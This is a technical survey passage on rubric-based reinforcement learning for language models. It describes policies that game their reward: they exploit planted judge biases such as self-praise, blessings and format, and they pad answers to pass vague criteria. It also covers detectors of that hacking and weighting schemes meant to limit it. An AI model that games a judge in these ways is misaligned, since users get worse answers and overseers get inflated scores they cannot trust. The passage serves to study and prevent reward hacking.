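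The judges' instructions may contribute to the near misses. They require a response to meet every part of a criterion, except that one item is enough when a list is introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". A weak judge could apply that exception too widely. The reference judges had the same instructions, so the wording alone can't explain the disagreements.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

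Checking every criterion with three expensive models is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured how probable the policy found those same answers with the checklist in its prompt and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the signal is

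$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without checklist}} - \ell_{\text{with checklist}}$$

This is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can see the criteria. The answers written with the criteria visible are a useful target because the reference judges scored them much higher. Even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 when it could see the checklist, while its ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

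Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Δ peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of training. Δ kept rising under the strong judges but stopped rising or fell back midway through training under the weak ones.

Stopping at that point helped only slightly in practice. Across three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The signal also can't reveal a fault in the checklist itself. In the strong-judge medical run, the signal kept improving even though judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers.

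### Planting a bias in the judge

With real judges, several weaknesses act at once and nobody knows in advance what the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known bias, in a setup they call CHERRL. One judge scores the response against the checklist as usual. A second looks for one irrelevant feature and returns 1 or 0, and the training reward is

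$$R = R_{\text{checklist}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is now the second judge's verdict. The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with group comparison on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with one bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or the special format on HealthBench, perhaps because both were rare there.

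They dated the start of hacking to the step where the two scores had separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones, and a value below 1 means it was less common. The last column gives the final score on a test of the trained skill, which was IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

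| Training data | Planted bias | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
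| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature the judge favored tended to accompany good responses. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' results and with the covariance formula for summed rewards, since training reinforces such a feature along with whatever made the response good. Self-praise, which mostly accompanied poor responses, took longest to appear and did the most damage. An experiment that stopped after 400 steps would have missed it on both datasets.

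All three VerInstruct policies finished training with scores below the untrained model's 31.7. On HealthBench, two of the biased runs still improved slightly on the untrained model's 42.8, so hacking can reduce the benefit of training without eliminating it.

The planted bonus is much larger than an ordinary false pass. On a reward that runs from 0 to 1, it equals ten of twenty equally weighted criteria, so it represents a habit that fools the judge on half the checklist. The policy found the biases in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. But the link between odds ratio and timing is based on six runs of one small model, and the "clean" checklist judge may have had its own biases.

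Wang, Hao and colleagues also tried to detect the hacking without seeing the two scores. An agent that compared responses from different stages of training found all six points where hacking began, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. A single response that praises itself can look normal, and the problem becomes clear only when most later responses do the same.

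### Training the judge on human verdicts

Developers can also try to train the judge to make fewer errors. Researchers at Meta (He et al.), whose policy had learned to praise its own answers, trained a judge on verdicts from human experts. They started with Llama 4 Maverick, the same model as the policy, and trained it to imitate the experts' written judgments on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the judge for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert.

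| Judge | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

The trained judge matched o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, but it was still far from agreeing with the experts on every criterion. He and colleagues report that it was also harder to fool during training than the original judge, but they give an example rather than a measured rate. The F1 scores come from a fixed set of responses and don't separate false passes from false fails, so they can't show whether the remaining errors average out or whether a policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

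## Whether weights can make the important criteria count

Even with a better judge, researchers must still decide how much each verdict should count. If a policy sacrifices an essential criterion to meet several easy ones, they can give the essential one more weight. But researchers use weights to express three different things: how much a criterion matters, how well its verdict indicates the quality of an answer, and how much the policy still has to learn about meeting it.

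Weighting criteria by importance can conflict with weighting them by how much the policy can learn from them. The most important criterion on the chest-pain checklist is telling the user to call emergency services. If every answer already does this, good and poor answers get the same verdict, and the policy has nothing left to learn from it. The criterion would then get a high weight based on importance but a weight close to zero based on learning.

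### Weights fixed in advance

Most checklist writers set importance weights before training. Answers that meet an essential criterion will always score higher than answers that miss it only if that criterion weighs more than all the others combined. On a list with 19 other criteria of weight 1, it would need a weight above 19. Gunjal and colleagues count an Essential item only 3.3 times as much as an Optional one. At most one criterion on a list can outweigh all the others combined.

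Equal weights make the problem worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which minor points of style together outweigh factual correctness, and notes that overlapping criteria give repeated credit for the same thing. Equal weights may also have unequal effects. If the reward adds up the judge's confidence that each criterion is met, instead of its yes/no verdicts, a criterion affects the total more when that confidence varies widely. Fan and colleagues show that this can happen even when the judge correctly separates met criteria from unmet ones.

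The weights also have to reflect how much each criterion matters. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* tested this on expert-written checklists from two benchmarks, GDPval (professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five experts, each with a one-line description. For a task on cardiac care before patients reach hospital, they included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. These simulated experts voted on whether each criterion was essential. The researchers then compared the criteria's ranking by weight with their ranking by votes, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

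The correlation averaged 0.195, and it was negative for 10 of 48 checklists, which tended to give more weight to the criteria that the panel considered less essential. But the panel included no humans, so some of these cases may be mistakes by GPT-5.5 and not by the experts who wrote the lists. Chance could also make a few short lists come out negative even if the experts had weighted them sensibly, because two unrelated rankings of ten items often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction.

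Changing the weights did not stop appropriateness from falling in the medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One control used the same criteria and still added them up, but with different weights. Averaged over three runs, appropriateness ended at 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights, and coverage ended at 32.0, compared with 32.1. This was only one alternative set of weights, so a better one may exist. The science checklists in the same paper already had unequal weights, and appropriateness fell there too.

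Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of absence criteria, which should discourage faults more directly. On RubricHub's medical prompts, the policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 3.1% to 8.5%, but on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 25.5% to 24.2%. Weights can only change how much the listed criteria count, so they can't penalize burying the key advice if no criterion does.

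Giving an essential criterion more weight does little good if vague statements are enough to pass it, because the heavier weight also increases the reward for a false pass. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that a judge had passed on a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%.

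### More weight where the responses differ

Adaptive schemes recalculate the weights during training from the policy's own results. An example for comparing them has two equally important criteria, one the policy meets 5% of the time and one it meets 40% of the time. In the simple model described earlier, the learning pressure on a criterion is its weight times p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. With equal weights, the 40% criterion therefore gets about five times as much pressure as the 5% criterion.

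Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, give more weight to criteria on which the candidate responses differ, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the reward. They call the method DIVA, short for discriminative variance weighting. For yes/no verdicts, the variance is p(1 − p), the same factor that already determines the pressure. If the weight is proportional to the variance, this factor enters twice, and the gap between the two criteria becomes

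$$\left(\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.95}\right)^2 \approx 25$$

The scheme gives more weight to the criteria on which the policy can improve fastest and less to those it rarely meets. If the essential criterion is one that the policy rarely meets, the weighting makes the original problem worse.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious version called POW3R. It keeps the human weights and multiplies each by a factor that starts at 1.

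1. After each pass through the training prompts, the code calculates the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts across 16 responses.
2. It divides this by the average for the criterion's category, such as truthfulness or style.
3. It averages the result with 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the criterion's factor a fifth of the way towards this value, so a single unusual group has little effect.
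5. It multiplies the human weights by the factors and gives every category an equal share of the reward.

For two criteria in the same category with steady pass rates, these settings limit the gap in pressure to about eightfold. *RuACT* uses another mild rule as a baseline. It multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), giving a gap of about sevenfold.

Tyagi and colleagues designed their method after measuring how a criterion's importance relates to how much a model can learn from it. They had two untrained models answer 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some about images. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every response, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. These criteria could not distinguish the responses, yet they carried 45% to 51% of the weight. The human weights had almost no correlation with how much the verdicts varied, and the verdicts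 on about half of the highest-weighted criteria did not vary at all.

But less of the training signal is lost than this suggests. Criteria with the same verdict for every response already have no effect in group comparison, which also cancels any uniform scaling of the rewards. Moving the weight from those criteria to all the others in equal proportion would therefore change nothing. Tyagi and colleagues report that their method widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%, but a wider spread has almost no effect by itself. The method can help only by changing the relative weights of the criteria that do vary, or by separating responses that would otherwise tie.

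A small group of responses also gives only a rough estimate of a criterion's pass rate. Yazdani and colleagues compared pass rates from separate groups of eight responses. For criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, which variance weighting favors, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.71. Variance weighting will therefore give some of the extra weight to criteria that varied in one group by chance.

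### More weight where the policy fails

*CompoWorld* does the opposite and raises the weight of criteria with low pass rates. Its agents carry out tasks that span several services, such as finding overdue tickets in a database and emailing the people responsible. Software checks the final state of each service. With p again the share of the group that meets the criterion, the weight is

$$w = \lambda + (1 - p)$$

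where λ is a positive constant that keeps every weight above zero. If λ is small, the 5% criterion gets a weight of about 0.95 and the 40% criterion about 0.60, which narrows the gap in pressure from fivefold to about threefold. With λ at 1, the gap would be about fourfold. The rule also moves the point of greatest pressure from a pass rate of 50% down to 33%. Removing the gap altogether would take a weight of 1/[p(1 − p)], which grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero.

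If the policy never passes a criterion, no weight on that criterion helps, as *CompoWorld* acknowledges. Training then needs some other way to produce a first success, such as showing the policy the criterion.

Failure rates also don't measure importance. Concentrating on the least reliable condition makes sense for an agent's task, which fails if any one condition fails, but the same rule could backfire on the chest-pain checklist. Suppose 95% of the policy's answers include advice to call emergency services but only 5% mention rest. With λ close to zero, the weights would be about 0.05 for the emergency call and 0.95 for rest. An answer that recommended rest and left out the emergency call would then score higher than one that did the reverse. Criteria that fail because they are badly worded, or because the judge wrongly rejects good answers, would gain weight too.

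Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, guards against this reversal. It sorts criteria into four classes (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication), each with a higher base weight than the one before. Because single criteria give too little data, it pools criteria of the same class that play a similar role. After each stage of training, a separate grading pass measures each group's failure rate L, and the code updates the group's adjustment τ:

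$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(L - \bar{L}), \qquad w = \omega\, e^{\tau}$$

Here ω is the base weight, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate over all groups, and η sets the size of each step. A group that fails more often than average therefore gains weight at every stage, up to a limit. With base weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, the adjustment could at most double or halve a weight. A further rule keeps the classes in order, so a nice-to-have criterion can't outweigh a must-have criterion of the same kind.

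A drawback of pooling is that a rarely met criterion loses weight if the policy usually meets the rest of its group. Fan and Yoon also point out that changing weights can't fix imprecise wording. If a criterion says "considers the patient's location" when it should say "asks for the patient's location", an answer that merely mentions regional differences will keep passing. They therefore revise the wording of criteria as well as the weights.

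### Scoring the checklist like an exam

Yazdani and colleagues use weights to express how much a verdict reveals about quality. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams, where a correct answer to a hard question says something different about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. It assumes that each response has a single underlying quality z, and that the probability of meeting a criterion is

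$$P = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion. The code then finds the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, and uses it as the reward. As the policy changes, the code keeps updating the network from new verdicts.

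This is not an ordinary weighted sum, because the effect of one verdict depends on the others. Unexpected verdicts move the estimate most, so meeting a hard criterion earns a lot and missing an easy one costs a lot. We can still compare it with the other schemes, because Yazdani and colleagues work out which weights would make a sum most sensitive to small differences in quality. With φ the height of the normal curve, they are proportional to

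$$\frac{a\,\varphi\big(a(z-b)\big)}{P(1-P)}$$

If our two criteria discriminate equally well, the one with a 5% pass rate gets about 1.35 times the weight of the other, which narrows the gap in pressure between them from fivefold to just under fourfold. Doubling a criterion's discrimination at the same pass rate doubles its weight.

The weighting model assumes that every criterion improves with the same quality, which could cause problems when criteria conflict. Long answers, for example, tend to meet more criteria about content and fewer about conciseness. The model would then treat a conciseness criterion as uninformative and give it little weight, although it may be the only one that limits length. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for checklists with such conflicts. Their own runs did not show the problem. Median answers were shorter than with the ordinary sum in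 all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, and the average reduction for each policy ranged from 11% to 48%.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored higher than ordinary group comparison by 1.7 points overall and 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria, but these scores measure only how many criteria the answers met. Each condition had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. With two other starting models, the overall differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Replacing the network's predictions with measured pass rates removed almost all of the gain, so reading the criteria seems to matter more than counting how often the policy meets them.

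They also simulated judge errors. When the errors affected particular criteria, the method stayed closer to the correct advantages than a simple count of criteria met did. When the judge was lenient towards long answers, the simple count did slightly better. This is a concern because checklist training tends to produce long answers.

### An equal say for each dimension

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) studied which kinds of criteria do worse as the total score rises. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's prompts and used GPT-5.4 to sort the criteria into broad dimensions, which for chat were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

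The total chat reward kept rising while the score for communication style stalled. The researchers then removed the part of each dimension's score that they could predict from the other dimensions, and found that what remained of communication style and factual reliability fell during training. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the style weight, declined steadily as the policy earned points by listing irrelevant or repeated material. The dimensions that improved had much more weight than those that stalled or fell.

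Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, makes responses compete within each dimension before combining the results.

1. For each response, the code calculates the weighted share of criteria met in each dimension.
2. Within each dimension, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It averages these results over the dimensions on the prompt's checklist, giving each the same weight.
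4. It standardizes the averages across the group to get the final advantages.

Suppose a checklist has nine criteria about facts and one about conciseness, all with equal weights. In a sum, conciseness is worth a tenth of the points. Under this method, it counts as much as the nine facts together, provided the responses differ on it. This protects a neglected quality, but it does so regardless of how important each dimension is. Because the code standardizes each dimension separately, a single false pass on the conciseness criterion can also have a large effect, whatever the criterion's weight.

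The table compares the schemes on the two example criteria, assuming that both are equally important and equally informative.

| Weighting | Weight of the 5% criterion relative to the 40% criterion | Pressure on the 40% criterion relative to the 5% criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 1 | 5 |
| Proportional to variance | 0.2 | 25 |
| POW3R, same category | 0.63 or more | up to 8 |
| Failure rate, small λ | 1.6 | 3 |
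| Rubric Response Theory | 1.35 | 4 |
| Fair-Race, each criterion its own dimension | 2.2 | 2 |

These figures describe the start of learning in a model with independent criteria, so they show the direction of each scheme's effect but not how much a real policy will improve. If both criteria belong to the same dimension, the Fair-Race method leaves the gap at fivefold.

### Tests that could reveal reward hacking

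A policy can meet more criteria without giving better answers, so a higher checklist score can't show that new weights have prevented reward hacking. Scoring with a different judge can expose tricks that work only on the training judge, but both judges will reward any padding that the checklist allows. Scoring with a new checklist of the same kind doesn't solve this either, as the rise in HealthBench coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed.

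Comparing whole answers without a checklist can reveal padding, though the judges may favor long answers. Criteria left out of the training reward can also reveal it, if they cover buried or excessive advice. Exams with known answers can reveal lost knowledge or poor reasoning, but a multiple-choice answer doesn't show how a model would advise a patient.

The table sorts the results by what the tests can detect. Each figure is the change in points compared with training on an ordinary summed reward.

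| Weighting | Tests that score checklists | Tests that could reveal hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fixed weights (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | −0.1 | −0.7 (physicians' consensus criteria) |
| Heavier absence criteria (Ryu and colleagues) | +0.7 | +5.4 and −0.8 (win rate against the untrained model) |
| POW3R (Tyagi and colleagues) | +1.6 to +3.1 | −0.1 to +1.6 (six image benchmarks) |
| Rubric Response Theory (Yazdani and colleagues) | +1.7; −0.2 and +0.1 with other models | – |
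| Fair-Race (Xia and colleagues) | +1.9 (HealthBench), +3.6 (ResearchQA) | +5.1 (Arena-Hard), +9.0 (GPQA-Diamond) |
| MetaRubric, whole method (Fan and Yoon) | +2.5 to +3.2 (HealthBench Hard) | +6.0 to +20.4 (PubMedQA) |

MetaRubric's large gains on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, can't be credited to its weights. The method also rewrites criteria, checks that the response contains evidence for each one, and adds a reward based on whether a second model can answer factual questions from the response alone. Similarly, *CompoWorld*'s average gain of 9.2 points on eight agent benchmarks comes from new tasks and training on successful examples as well as from the weighting.

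Tyagi and colleagues have the most carefully designed study of an adaptive scheme. They trained three models on each of two datasets, averaged three runs per setting and used a separate judge for the final scores. POW3R beat the plain sum on the checklists in all six cases. A little under half of the average gain came from giving each category an equal share, before any adaptive weighting. The image benchmarks show that the models did not lose ability elsewhere, but most of these benchmarks provide little evidence about whether long answers became padded.

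The evidence on variance weighting is mixed. Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate with Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares whole answers. In single runs by Yazdani and colleagues, DIVA scored 0.7 points lower than the ordinary sum on weighted checklist points, and POW3R scored 0.9 points higher.

The Fair-Race results are the best evidence that the balance between criteria affects hacking. With the ordinary sum, the win rate on Arena-Hard peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% over the last third of training, although the training reward kept rising. With equal dimensions, the win rate averaged 72.5%. The two policies earned nearly the same total reward throughout, so the improvement did not come from slower training or from earning more reward. Conciseness still declined with equal dimensions, but less than with the ordinary sum.

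The method helped least in medicine, where the summed reward had done the most damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It raised the HealthBench score by 1.9 points, about as much as leaving out criteria at random during training. Xia and colleagues attribute the small gain to the medical checklists, whose weight was already spread more evenly across dimensions than in the chat and science checklists.

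## Whether requiring criteria jointly works better than adding them

A medical checklist may have several essential criteria, but when scores are added, at most one criterion can outweigh all the others combined. Some researchers have therefore changed the scoring rule so that credit for one criterion depends on whether the answer meets others.

The chest-pain checklist shows how these rules differ. Its weights are 5 for the emergency call, 3 for warning signs, and 1 each for rest and plain language. The grouped version in the table pairs the emergency call with the warning signs, and rest with plain language. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets both criteria in that group.

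| Rule | Emergency call only | Everything except the emergency call | Emergency call and warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gate: no credit without the emergency call | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Soft dependence: the other criteria keep a fifth of their credit without it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A veto works like a gate but responds to a fault, so that recommending a dangerous dose, for example, would cancel the whole reward.

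Grouping criteria can favor the worse answer. In the table, an answer that only says to call emergency services ranks below one that never mentions them. Grouping protects an essential criterion only when the policy can also meet the other criteria in its group.

### How joint credit changes the incentive

In a plain sum, raising a criterion's pass rate always pays the same, whatever else the answer contains. For a group G with total weight $w_G$, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives a different rate. If the policy meets the criteria independently, then

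$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_G}{W}\prod_{j \in G,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a group has four criteria, each worth 5% of the total weight. If the criteria are added up, raising one pass rate by ten percentage points adds 0.005 to the average reward. If they are required jointly, the same improvement adds about 0.015 when the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but less than 0.002 if one of those three has a pass rate of only 10%. Compared with a sum, the joint requirement therefore gives about three times as much reward for improving a criterion when the others are usually met, and about a third as much when one of them usually fails.

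In the simple model of learning used earlier, the pressure on a criterion becomes

$$\frac{w_G}{W}\,(1-p_i)\prod_{j \in G} p_j$$

For two equally weighted criteria with pass rates of 5% and 40%, a sum puts five times as much pressure on the easier one as on the harder one. If the two are grouped so that a response must meet both, the harder one gets 1.6 times as much pressure as the easier one. However, grouping reduces the pressure on both criteria, by 90% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one. It also makes the signal rarer, because the policy would meet both criteria in only 2% of responses, and about 85% of sets of eight responses would contain none that did.

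The medical training runs only weakly support this account. Groups missing one criterion at the start were completed more often by step 300 than groups missing more, as the derivative predicts. But the same was true under the plain sum, so joint credit may not be the cause.

### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

He and colleagues compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions: an all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mixture of the two. The table gives the percentage of AdvancedIF prompts on which the model met every criterion. The categories cover single requests with many instructions, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions from the developer's system prompt.

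| Training reward | Complex requests | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 (printed as 55.7) |

He et al. conclude that a stricter reward works better, with the mixture falling between the other two. But the average they report for the mixture, 55.7, is the same as its score on complex requests, which suggests a copying error. Its three category scores average 52.8, which puts the mixture last.

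The all-or-nothing reward's lead is also less certain than the averages suggest. The fraction reward scored 8 points higher on instructions from earlier turns, the largest category with 736 of the 1,645 prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the all-or-nothing reward's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to about 2. On complex requests, the fraction reward left the model 11 points worse than before training, which is hard to explain by leniency alone.

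The test gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, and He and colleagues suggest that their reward did better partly because it scores responses the same way. A policy that meets nine of ten criteria on every prompt would score zero, while one that meets all ten on half the prompts and none on the rest would score 50%, even though it meets fewer criteria overall. The results therefore can't show which reward led the model to meet more criteria.

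*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) scores policies both by requiring all criteria jointly and by adding them. It trained three smaller models with each reward. Programs checked constraints such as length, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest. These are its AdvancedIF results, in percent.

| Model | Training reward | Prompts with every criterion met | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 44.3 | 79.2 |
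| | All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 79.7 |
| | Fraction met | 46.0 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.5 | 71.3 |
| | All-or-nothing | 32.1 | 72.3 |
| | Fraction met | 30.9 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 33.4 | 72.0 |
| | All-or-nothing | 35.3 | 73.5 |
| | Fraction met | 36.3 | 73.5 |

The two rewards differ by no more than 1.3 points here, and the all-or-nothing reward does not reduce the share of criteria met. Across all four instruction-following tests, the all-or-nothing reward scored higher in 15 of 21 comparisons. Its largest leads, of 8 and 10 points, were with the Llama model, which became unstable when trained on the fraction reward and dropped sharply in accuracy partway through.

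*Rubrics to Tokens* attributes this instability to ambiguity, because responses that meet different criteria can get the same fraction. Its remedy adds a more precise signal to either reward. A small model predicts which words are relevant to each constraint, and those words get extra credit or blame. With this addition, the Llama model trained stably on the fraction reward, and its score for meeting every AdvancedIF criterion rose from 36.3% to 37.6%. The signal can therefore be made less ambiguous without a hard rule.

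### Grouping the same medical criteria

Instruction lists are short, and the user wants every item on them. Medical checklists are longer and mix essential advice with optional detail, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested groups of criteria within each checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted each checklist's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care. When the task is deciding how urgently a patient needs help, the phases are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

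In the simplest version, the judge sees the original criteria word for word and gives each group one verdict on whether all its criteria hold. The full method, ProRubric, replaces each group's criteria with a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

The table compares these rewards in the same Qwen3-4B training setup as before, where the plain sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. The last column shows how much of that loss each alternative avoided.

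| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | – |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | – |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| Whole-list scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38% |
| Full method without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 30% |
| Full method with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 37% |
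| Full method with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 39% |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost in training, and whole-list scoring recovered 10.7. Both also raised coverage, so the recovery did not come merely from the policy learning less. But every version left the policy's appropriateness at least 17 points below the untrained model's.

Two versions that don't strictly require criteria to be met together did about as well as the full method. The partial-credit version scores each group of criteria from 0 to 3, and whole-list scoring rates the entire response from 1 to 10. The researchers therefore don't claim that a hard requirement is better. In all the successful versions, the judge considers several criteria at once instead of giving separate verdicts for the code to add.

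Even the hard version is less strict than multiplying the verdicts, because the judge gives one yes or no for a whole group of criteria and can overlook a minor omission. When all the criteria were in a single group, 63% to 66% of response groups had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. If the judge had strictly required all of the roughly 30 criteria, nearly all response groups would probably have tied, because the untrained policy rarely meets most of a medical checklist. The judge was probably applying a looser overall standard.

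Other tests also show a benefit from grouping, but they don't establish a ranking of the methods. With Qwen3-8B, grouping recovered 11.4 of the 33 points lost by training on the sum, and whole-list scoring recovered 18.1. When GPT-5.6-luna judged the 4B policies, simple grouping scored 22.4 and the full method 20.3, compared with 14.4 for the sum and 33.7 for the untrained model. In comparisons without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the full method's answers to the untrained model's in 67% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

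The benefit also depends on the kind of task. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. In science, the full method, which both groups and rewords the criteria, recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost. Methods that kept the criteria separate or grouped them in their original wording recovered at most 3.2. Rewording each criterion individually helped little, so the gain in science seems to need both grouping and rewording.

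Changes to the criteria and to how they are combined can reinforce each other. Adding a criterion to keep answers relevant and within scope raised appropriateness to 34.2 when the criteria were summed, 43.1 with the full method, and 44.1 with whole-list scoring. The last result recovers 64% of the original loss, partly because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

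A penalty for moving away from the original model also worked better with grouping. With a penalty a quarter as strong as the plain sum had needed, the full method scored 48.0 on appropriateness and kept 3.9 points of the gain in coverage. The plain sum with the stronger penalty scored 49.3 but kept only 1.8 points. The penalty halved the average length of the grouped policy's answers, to 4,900 characters.

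### Gates and vetoes

A gate can apply to only the essential criteria and leave partial credit for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses this kind of gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is labeled essential or additional, and the reward is zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the criteria. Responses that repeat themselves in a loop or mix languages also get zero.

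If every response in a group fails the gate, all of them score zero and the policy learns nothing from their other differences. This would happen often when the policy rarely meets an essential criterion. A plain sum would still provide a signal from the other criteria, though it might favor the wrong answers. A gate therefore works best for requirements the policy already meets some of the time.

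The method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 image benchmarks than training on final answers only. It also introduced checklists, exact checks on individual criteria and a specially trained judge, so these gains don't measure the effect of the gate alone.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto for a similar purpose. Its checklists for image questions include pitfalls, such as describing an object that isn't there. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. If no pitfall is confirmed, the reward combines the correctness of the answer with the weighted share of criteria met. Adding the checklist raised the average score on a set of general and academic benchmarks from 66.3 to 67.7, but Tian and colleagues did not compare versions with and without the veto.

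A veto is also wrong if the verdict behind it is wrong. Their judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so a mistake in the written criterion could cancel the reward for a correct answer.

### Letting one criterion discount another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a softer rule in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They argue that some credit and penalties make sense only if another condition holds. For example, an answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

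The GEAR method represents these conditions as links between criteria. Before training, a language model reads each checklist and marks which criteria depend on which others. It sorts the links into three types, each with a retention factor that sets how much of a criterion's score remains if its condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all.

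During training, the judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1. The code then works from the basic conditions to the criteria that depend on them, and adjusts each score:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product covers every criterion j that criterion i depends on, $q_j$ is the adjusted score of j, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the retention factor. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

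Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence well but only 0.2 for getting the evidence right. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score is

$$0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.324$$

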